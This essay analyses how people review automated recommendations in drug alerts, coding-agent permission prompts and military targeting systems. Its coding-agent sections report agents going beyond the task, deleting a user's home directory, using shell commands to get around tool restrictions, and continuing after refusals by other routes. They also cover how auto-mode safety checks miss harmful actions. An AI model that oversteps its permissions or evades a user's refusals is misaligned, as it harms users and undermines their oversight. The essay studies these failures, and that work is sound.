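The trial included 1,981 clinicians by the published count, or 1,971 in Strom and Schinnar's account, most of them doctors in training. Half of them got the new alert, a window that blocked the order if they ordered warfarin or the antibiotic for a patient already on the other. They had to stop the antibiotic before prescribing warfarin, and to prescribe the antibiotic they had to phone the pharmacy and explain that the need was urgent. They could also enter one accepted reason on the screen, the prevention of a particular type of pneumonia, but they did so for only seven alerts.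 The other half didn't see the window, and a pharmacist phoned them about the risk, as was already the practice.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes.

| | Near-hard stop | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who triggered an alert | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts | 194 | 148 (recorded but not shown) |
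| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

These percentages are shares of alerts, and the 55 clinicians in the alert group triggered three or four each on average, so one persistent doctor could count several times. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that the alert cut the odds of reordering by 88 percent. In the unadjusted figures, the share of alerts followed by a reorder fell by half, from 86.5 to 42.8 percent. The 10-minute limit may also make the new alert look more effective than it was, since some pharmacists may not have phoned by then. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end.

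Four patients in the alert group had treatment delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The university's ethics board still considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial after six months instead of the planned seven. Before the trial, the same board had questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group an alert that seemed certain to work.

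The trial's main measure counted an alert as a success if the doctor did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes, so it would have counted some of these delays as successes. A doctor might not reorder because they realise that the combination is dangerous, or because they give up on a drug the patient needs.

Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that nobody knows whether the alert did more good than harm. If the difference between the two groups' response rates also applies to patients, the alert kept roughly 23 of the 52 patients off the combination, at least for a while. If one in twenty of those 23 would have bled seriously, the alert prevented about one serious bleed. It also caused four delays. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how dangerous those delays were, and three days without an antibiotic can be as harmful as a bleed.

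Making an alert harder to reject burdens doctors who have a good reason as much as those who don't. Some patients need both drugs, including some with HIV, and according to Penn Medicine about 300 patients a year at its two hospitals still received them together after the trial. Requiring a phone call made overrides depend on whether doctors had time to call as well as on how urgent their cases were.

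Easier exceptions would have helped, but doctors would also have had to notice them. The on-screen exemption covered one kind of preventive treatment, but the alert, as Strom and Schinnar quote it, mentioned only the phone call. The alert also offered no exception for a patient who needed warfarin while staying on the antibiotic. A hospital that wants to keep such a block could have the software notify a pharmacist whenever a doctor abandons a blocked order, so that someone checks within hours whether the patient is still without treatment.

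### What doctors enter as a reason

Requiring a reason for each override is a middle option between allowing free overrides and blocking them. In the Saudi hospitals, doctors who overrode an alert had to choose a reason from a menu, but for 37.7 percent of overrides they chose "no overridden reason selected". For another 43.3 percent they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that the doctor overrode the alert. Together, these two options account for 81 percent of all overrides.

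The system then invited doctors to explain in their own words. They did so for 13,461 of 4.2 million overrides, but 68 percent of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh", so about one override in a thousand had a readable explanation. UK caseworkers' heavy use of "not listed" looks like a milder version of the same behaviour.

More specific menus don't necessarily produce better information. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons for overriding an alert in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found that such answers reveal little about alert fatigue. But software could check whether the doctor follows through. If no blood test follows within a few days, the hospital could remind the doctor, which would be more useful than a second warning at the time of the order.

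Doctors' reasons for overriding an alert can be informative when the alert is narrow. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times, and the most common reason they gave was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement. They also wrote 98 comments, including that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug or that the alert disrupted their work. The alert's designers can act on such comments, whether or not writing them improved any decision.

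It is harder to establish whether having to give a reason improves doctors' decisions. At the Shanghai hospital, 97 percent of prescriptions with a written reason went through. Pharmacists could review the reasons, but the software issued the prescription if they didn't respond within 30 seconds, and only 1,384 of the 25,844 prescriptions with a reason reached a pharmacist. Pharmacists objected to about 20 percent of the prescriptions they gave a verdict on. If they had reviewed the rest and objected at the same rate, they would have objected to almost 5,000 more.

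### Filtering alerts with machine learning

A hospital can also keep overrides easy and show fewer useless alerts. Most alerts come from fixed rules, but machine learning can consider more of a patient's history, such as whether the patient has already tolerated the drug.

Sheba Medical Center in Israel introduced such a system, called MedAware. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026), a collection of case studies, reports that it produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's rule-based system. The alerts were five times as relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescription changes. For a doctor who used to see 100 alerts a day and spent 10 seconds on each, the reduction would save more than 16 minutes a day.

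The figure for changed prescriptions is probably the share of alerts that led to a change. If so, the total number of changes fell by about 92 percent, because there were a hundredth as many alerts and each was eight times as likely to lead to a change. Whether that fall was an improvement or a danger depends on whether any of the lost changes would have prevented harm.

At two academic medical centres in Boston, MedAware produced 10,668 alerts, 68 percent of which the existing system would not have produced. Reviewers considered about 80 percent of a sample clinically valid. Machine learning can therefore find errors that fixed rules miss, as well as remove false alarms. But reviewing a system's alerts can't reveal the errors it misses. To estimate how many it misses, pharmacists would have to examine a random sample of prescriptions that triggered no alert.

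Some filters learn from how each doctor has responded to past alerts, which is risky where doctors have been overriding alerts they should have followed. The doctors in Nanji and colleagues' study overrode 78 percent of alerts about kidney function, and reviewers considered few of those overrides justified. A filter trained on these doctors' responses could learn to hide such alerts. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) found that studies had shown such filters to be feasible only at single sites.

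Pharmacists can filter alerts before doctors see them. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) describes software that sends its alerts to pharmacists, who pass on only the ones that matter. In tests, between 14 and 57 percent of its alerts were correct, so in the worst case a pharmacist would read about seven alerts to find a correct one. The paper cites a study of another system in which pharmacists' filtering raised the share of correct alerts reaching doctors from 20 to 71 percent. Pharmacists still have to spend time on the alerts they filter out.

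Better rules can make alerts much more effective without machine learning. When nine intensive care units in the Netherlands limited interaction alerts to the drug pairs that are dangerous in intensive care, their use of high-risk combinations fell by 12 percent. At a hospital in Shanghai, pharmacists corrected the dosage rule for a children's nasal spray, and the number of prescriptions it flagged rose from between two and four a month to more than 3,000. Over the year, the hospital stopped 85 percent of the prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose of the spray. These alerts were specific, and doctors could fix the problem in seconds, so evidently doctors don't ignore alerts just because there are many of them.

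### From drug alerts to AI recommendations

Drug alerts show that making recommendations easy to reject is not enough to get people to reject the right ones. If an office's AI gave mostly poor advice, removing the rejection form would probably lead caseworkers to dismiss its good advice too. That is much less likely when the AI is right 95 percent of the time, so easy rejection is safer in that case.

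The warfarin trial is a more direct warning for offices that make it hard to reject a recommendation. A caseworker who has to reach a manager before rejecting a recommended suspension may let a mistaken one go ahead because the manager is in a meeting. The claimant then loses the payments even though the caseworker spotted the mistake. As in the trial, the office's records would show only that the caseworker followed the recommendation.

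The override rates themselves don't apply to AI recommendations, because a drug alert arrives after the doctor has seen the patient and chosen a treatment. A doctor who clicks past the alert keeps their own decision, but a caseworker who clicks Accept without looking adopts the software's decision when no person has made one. Haste therefore leads doctors to rely too little on drug alerts, while it leads caseworkers to rely too much on AI recommendations and programmers to approve a coding agent's requests unread.

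Override rates are more useful for predicting what happens when an office adds warnings to its own Accept button. If a message appeared every time a caseworker accepted a recommendation without opening the file, caseworkers would probably soon dismiss it the way doctors dismiss duplicate-drug alerts. They would be more likely to heed rare warnings. In a review of hard stops reported by TechTarget, one study attributed clinicians' acceptance of the blocks to how rarely they appeared.

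## Coding agents: permission prompts that users almost always approve

Programmers who use a coding agent can get dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post by Anthropic about its own coding agent. Clinicians, by contrast, may rarely see a hard stop.

A coding agent uses an AI model to propose an action, such as editing a file or running a command. Software on the programmer's computer carries out the action, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. One session can include hundreds of actions, usually with the same file access as the programmer. To prevent damage, the software can ask for approval before an action. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found these prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined.

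### What follows a yes and a no

Approving and refusing take almost the same number of steps in Claude Code's prompts, because yes and no are both options on the same short menu, but the effort differs after the user chooses.

If the programmer chooses yes, the agent runs the command and carries on. Anthropic's documentation says that a plain no normally stops the agent, which then waits for a new instruction, but that if the programmer adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and keeps working. To refuse without halting the work, the programmer therefore has to understand the command, decide what is wrong with it and write an explanation.

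Understanding the command can be the hardest part of reviewing an approval prompt. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense line of script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched the result. Short commands can reveal even less. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains, so the user has to open that file to check it properly.

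Some prompts also let the programmer tell Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command. In older versions, programmers could do this by accident, because pressing Shift+Tab while typing a comment approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment.

### What a 97 percent approval rate hides

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93 percent of permission prompts. The August post reported 97 percent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but most commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone can't show whether they do.

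An experiment in the August post gives better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment, away from their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it.

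The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic also gave the commands to the automated check in its "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the user's request. The check blocked 937, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only 6 that they refused, so adding human review to the check would have raised the number stopped only to 943.

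Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This pattern fits approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many approval requests. But people who have seen 50 harmless prompts also have good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. A break should reduce fatigue but not change that expectation. Testers who approved prompts quickly may also have reached 50 prompts more often than careful readers. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

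Fatigue can't be the whole problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. The condition given earlier suggests that careful checks may also save too little time to be worthwhile. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful check catches four in five of these, and the programmer loses three hours by approving one. Checking a command then saves less than 9 seconds on average, which is enough time to skim the command but not to open the script it runs. The testers had even less reason to check, since they had no code of their own to lose.

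Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Forty-eight percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful review defeats the point of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

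Seventy-seven percent of them also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it depends on dangerous requests looking unusual.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 percent have chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or used a mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, and found that the user's review was a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge. Some reports involved both. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a prompt that worked,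 so these counts don't show how often prompts fail. But they suggest that much of the harm from prompts comes from leading people to switch them off.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code can also research a task and write a plan before it edits anything. Users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of requests for individual actions.

A plan is probably easier to question than a single command because it describes the work in the programmer's own terms. Someone who asked for a faster login page can see that replacing the database goes too far, but might not recognise the first command that starts replacing it. A plan also comes once, before the work starts, whereas command prompts keep arriving while the programmer is doing something else.

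Rejecting a plan also takes little effort. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, lists three standard answers: approve the plan and let the agent work in auto mode, approve it but review each edit, or choose "No, keep planning" and say what to change. The programmer can also edit the plan in a text editor. After a refusal, the programmer has nothing to undo and normally gets a better plan.

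But the gap doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully. A plan contains many decisions, and a user who dislikes any one of them may reject the whole plan. If a plan contains 16 decisions and users object to each 3 percent of the time, they will reject about 39 percent of plans without paying any extra attention.

Plans may also be wrong more often than commands, many of which only run a test or list some files. Some users who reject a plan may not object to it, because "keep planning" is also how they add a detail they forgot to mention. And people who choose to see a plan may be more inclined to review it. To compare attention directly, Anthropic would have to plant equally serious mistakes in plans and commands, but it reports such a test only for commands.

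Reviewing a plan can't replace all later checks. Zhong and colleagues found 130 reports in which the model had taken a wrong action. It pursued the wrong goal in 76, went beyond the task in 50 and misused a tool in 27, again with some overlap. A careful reader of a plan could catch some of the first two kinds, but rarely the third. In one case, a plan to delete a stray file would have looked fine, but the file was named "~", which also stands for the user's home directory, and the agent deleted that directory.

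### Checking before the end

Programmers can also check partway through a task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents. When something went wrong, the participants usually went back through the steps to find the first mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. Checking often takes time, but waiting longer between checks leaves more steps to search and redo. The researchers then built a model that schedules checks to minimize the expected total time.

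They then tested it with 48 people who supervised agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Participants did each kind of task twice, once with checks at points the model chose and once with a single check at the end. Tasks took 13.5 percent less time with intermediate checks, averaging 229 seconds instead of 265, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Each check also took 38 percent less time, because people had to review only the steps since the last one.

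Almost all the time saved by intermediate checks came from catching early mistakes. The checks cut time by about 29 percent when the agent went wrong early and 2 percent when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it went wrong late. This supports reviewing a plan, the earliest possible check, although Zhou and colleagues suggest this without testing it.

The agents in the study were unreliable by current standards. The researchers assumed that 7 to 12.5 percent of steps would go wrong, so about two-thirds of tasks would contain a mistake. If only 1 percent of steps went wrong, about 8 percent of eight-step tasks would contain a mistake, and most intermediate checks would find nothing.

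### Fewer prompts through rules

One possible remedy for approval fatigue is to let people make common decisions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride and sorting email. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

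One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an automated check let some actions through and users were prompted about the rest. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Ask about every action | Automated check | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
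| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The rules reduced the number of prompts but also blocked fewer unrequested actions. The total time saved compared with asking every time was small enough to be due to chance. Participants mostly avoided deciding in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them when the assistant asked.

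People with rules approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40 percent in the group that saw every action. Yan's experiment does not establish why. Those who had chosen "never" for a category of actions got no prompts for it, so the remaining answers in that category came from people more open to such actions. Some people with rules may also have assumed that their rules had already removed the worst requests.

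Going beyond the request can be harmless. Eighty-eight percent of the people who saw every prompt let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many probably welcomed it. But when people with rules were prompted about an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

In the automated group, the check referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people still approved 46 percent of them. Selecting the right cases for review helps little if reviewers then approve them without much scrutiny.

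### Prompts that show effects

Prompts can also make a command's effects clear. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look safe on their own but not in context. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user can't detect the problem from the final request alone, because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

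The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. One group saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. A second group also saw the action's exact details, such as the file and recipient. A third saw these details, the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The last group saw the same facts, but with a statement of the action's effect (for instance, that the file contained full invoice data) and links to the steps that supported the statement.

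| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the effect seems to have helped a little more than the log and saved about five seconds, but the difference in unsafe approvals could be chance. The statement made no difference when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps.

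Better prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for the short descriptions. A programmer might accept the extra time for ten prompts a day, but with hundreds, they would probably start skimming the prompts or switch them off.

People also refused slightly more safe requests when they saw the effects. If the true figures match the table and one request in 100 is unsafe, they would refuse about 19 more safe requests for each extra unsafe one they caught. That could still be worthwhile, because redirecting the agent after a wrong refusal may take a minute or two, while a leak of confidential invoices can't be undone.

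Even with the shortest prompt, the volunteers refused 45 percent of unsafe requests, and Yan's participants refused about 60 percent when they saw every action. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 percent. Clearer wording may explain some of the difference, since Yan's prompts described each action in plain language. But people in the two studies also had much more reason to check, because half the requests in one and seven of 18 in the other should have been refused. Both studies therefore probably overstate how well the same prompts would work in a long session where nearly every request is safe.

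### Making changes easy to undo

To answer an approval prompt, people have to predict what a command will do. If the software can undo the command, they can look at what it did and then decide whether to keep the result. This makes checking and rejecting easier, and reduces the damage from a careless approval.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that each prompt show whether and how the user can reverse the action. Several of their interviewees already considered this when deciding. One was wary of requests to delete files, but relied on backups and on Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of code, to recover from mistakes. This information would help programmers save their attention for actions they can't reverse.

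Users often can't fully repair the damage. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether repair was possible, 40 percent involved at least some permanent loss, 29 percent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 percent were easy to repair. Git can't restore changes that the programmer hadn't yet saved in it, or files outside the project.

The researchers built a file system, YoloFS, that makes more changes reversible. When the agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the original unchanged. The agent sees the changed version and keeps working. YoloFS saves a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect the effects and go back if something went wrong. At the end, the user sees a list of changed, deleted and renamed files and can keep or discard the changes with one command.

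A list of changes comes closer than a permission prompt to making it as easy to question the agent's work as to accept it. A login key added for a stranger is much easier to spot in the list than inside an installation script. Rejecting everything takes no more typing than accepting it, though it can waste a lot of work if there is one bad change among fifty good ones.

In 11 tests with hidden destructive effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in storage, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and needed less input from the user. But the system helps only if somebody notices the problem, and users may skim a long list of changes as readily as they skim prompts. About half of the survey respondents in Salerno and colleagues' study said they check the result after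 the agent finishes.

A final review comes too late to prevent some harms, such as an agent reading a password and sending it elsewhere. Restoring files can't undo that, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files. These prompts name the file the agent is trying to open, not the command it is trying to run.

### Refusing a command or an approach

A refusal may not stop the agent from reaching the same result another way. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests while using OpenAI's Codex to fix a fault. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new method respected the refusals.

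This persistence is often useful. If a programmer refuses one way of installing a package, the agent should look for another. But someone who refuses to let it open a password file probably also doesn't want it to get the password from somewhere else. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out an entire approach.

Without that choice, refusing can take much more effort than accepting. If there are five ways to delete a folder, the programmer may have to recognise and refuse all five, while the agent needs only one yes to go ahead. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which agents could use shell commands to get around a restriction on built-in tools. For instance, an agent that couldn't open a file with its usual tool could print the contents with a command.

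A user can explain the wider objection in a comment, but the agent still has to interpret and follow it. In 56 of the 290 reports, the model failed to follow instructions, sometimes because they had dropped out of its working memory during a long session. A rule that the software enforces, such as "never open this file", is more dependable because it protects the file whatever command the agent tries. But no simple rule can enforce an objection such as "don't solve this by weakening the tests".

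Developers who build agents with Anthropic's tools can already let users change an action before approving it, reject it with a reason or suggest an alternative. Changing "delete these files" to "move them to a backup folder" could take less effort than refusing the command and explaining why.

### Removing the prompt

Anthropic has mostly chosen to stop asking users to approve each action. It began making auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, users produce about 25 percent more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). A gain in speed is plausible because agents can work for hours without waiting for someone to click. But people who adopt auto mode may already have been more productive or may use agents for different work, and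 the number of pull requests is a poor measure of their quality.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode, an AI model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Still, together with the testers' results, the gap suggests that the automated check protects a typical user better than prompts do.

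The main objection to auto mode is that it removes the programmer's chance to question an action instead of making it easier, because the action never appears on the screen. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, which removes another chance to object.

Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved because instructions are imprecise and an AI reviewer can't recover information the user never gave. They also point out that no product they examined relied on an AI model alone to judge whether an action was safe. The second point is weaker now that Claude Code uses automated review by default, though it still returns to manual approval if the review keeps blocking the agent.

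Their first argument holds up better. In March, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what its employees wanted, and it missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request doesn't make clear whether the agent may overwrite its history, which the user could have clarified in seconds.

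Anthropic conceded in that post that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users who give up prompts can still interrupt the agent, and experienced users do so more often. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article about an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions and interrupted the agent in about 5 percent of turns. Users with around 750 sessions used automatic approval in over 40 percent of sessions and interrupted in about 9 percent of turns. But interrupting depends on noticing a problem in time. Six of the eight people whom Zhou and colleagues first observed said that being able to step in left them unsure when to check.

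In auto mode, programmers can also set rules that still require prompts for a few kinds of action. A team could let agents edit and test code freely but require approval before they touch a live database. If each request stated the action's effect and whether anyone could undo it, reading it properly would take perhaps half a minute, a few times a day. Anthropic's experiment can't show how well people would answer such rare requests, because its testers had been approving routine ones throughout the session.

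## Military targeting aids: questioning a recommendation under time pressure

A programmer can usually leave an agent's request until there is time to read it, but an officer reviewing a proposed air strike may have only a few minutes before the aircraft runs low on fuel or the target drives away.

Armed forces use decision-support systems to search large amounts of intelligence and suggest what to attack. According to Fortune (2024), the Israeli military's Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely their phone data, photos and social connections matched those of known militants. Another Israeli system, Gospel, suggests places to attack. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes it as linking a suspected militant to a building, which in Gaza would probably be the family home. Intelligence officers review the suggestions. An article in the legal journal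 JUSTICE says that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

Commanders value these systems mainly for their speed. A former Israeli military leader told reporters that one tool did a week's work in 30 minutes, according to the NZ Herald. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a US Army unit of 20 people using the Maven Smart System performed about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff.

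An army that gets target suggestions faster has to add reviewers or spend less time on each review. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. If a thorough review takes four hours, the human-led process needs 400 hours of review a year, while the AI system needs 200 hours a day, or 25 people working eight-hour shifts.

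### "20 seconds for each target"

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI targeting system. One said they would spend "20 seconds for each target", according to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a Utrecht University research project. At its peak, the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. Reviewing that many would take one person about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and more than 6,000 hours at 10 minutes each.

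According to Sharma, writing for an Indian defence institute, the Israeli military describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. That description doesn't show how long officers spent on each name. Opinio Juris argues that such tools could be a useful starting point if enough analysts then examined each suggestion, so the main question is whether analysts did this with Lavender.

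Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the claim that reviews took only seconds was probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. A Georgia Tech (2026) article similarly argues that lax rules of engagement probably mattered more than automation bias. Hurried reviews and lax rules could both have contributed. But if the rules allow a strike on weak evidence, an officer can check a recommendation carefully, find that it meets the rules and approve it, even if rejecting it would be easy.

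### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Many writers on military AI assume that reviewers will approve whatever the system suggests. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), for example, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that automation bias, short deadlines and machine speed turn supervision into rubber-stamping.

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested this assumption in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants read simulated strike scenarios and decided whether to approve an attack. The intelligence came from either the AI system or human analysts, and expected harm to civilians was much higher in some scenarios than in others.

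Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from people, especially when expected civilian harm was high. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. Neither this account nor the paper's abstract gives the approval rates needed to tell how large the difference was.

The scenarios in the second experiment came with three pieces of source data, according to a reader's summary of the paper under the security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky says that more detailed information eliminated the gap between AI and human intelligence. Explanation features also promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations, according to the abstract.

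The experiments compare trust in AI with trust in human analysts, but do not measure how often people approve bad strikes. Suppose 40 of 100 proposed strikes are justified, and officers approve 70 when the proposals come from analysts and 60 when they come from an AI. By this measure the officers trust the AI less, yet they still approve at least 20 AI-proposed strikes they should have rejected. Reluctance to approve strikes that would kill many civilians may also be good judgement, and perhaps officers should be as reluctant when a human analyst recommends them.

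For the same reason, closing the gap may not be an improvement. Source data would help if it led officers to approve more justified strikes and fewer unjustified ones. But officers might instead approve more of both, as people did with the written explanations from the fictional assistant Theta. To find out, researchers would have to include in their tests recommendations with known errors that the source data exposes.

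The reader's summary also says that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful toward the enemy approved more strikes. If so, reviewers using the same interface could approve more strikes after an attack on their own country than in a quieter period.

### Identifying aircraft at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin used a task with right and wrong answers. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

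Participants judged from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a 10- or 7-second limit and parts of the aircraft obscured. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The software described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly made the advice right or wrong.

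The researchers counted switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias, and failing to switch to a right one as algorithm aversion. They used only the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Automation bias, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Automation bias, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
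| Algorithm aversion, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to switch to a wrong answer, but the two groups had almost the same rate of aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice.

The aversion figures are probably far too high, because they seem to include people who already agreed with the AI. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so cadets should have received advice in about 524 rounds. The reported percentages are based on 516 rounds, which is nearly all of them. The AI was right in about half of these (258), and the researchers counted 229 of those as aversion. But cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right without help. In most of the 229 rounds, they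 had probably chosen the right answer before the AI confirmed it, and had nothing to change.

The researchers caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. The AI's advice was also right only half the time, so anyone who could identify the aircraft better than chance did best to ignore it, though participants didn't know this.

The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is better evidence, but it doesn't show that training caused the difference. The public got 52 percent correct in practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge and experience of AI, age and sex. None of these factors predicted automation bias, which makes it less likely that the cadets' AI education explains the result.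 The two groups also took part at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible in real work, but here the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

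The order of the task also matters. Everyone identified the aircraft before seeing the advice, like the people in the meal experiment who chose an ingredient first. An officer who starts with a name from Lavender has no earlier answer to defend. The cadets could also check the advice against a picture, while an officer may have only a score.

### When easier rejection would make decisions worse

Other experiments also did not find automatic acceptance. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices*, the Australian Army Research Centre reports that AI inputs made no detectable difference to decisions, apparently because people trusted what they could perceive directly. In a study for the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) found that people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms. The recommendations in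 Hood's study were about software settings, so it is weak evidence about air strikes.

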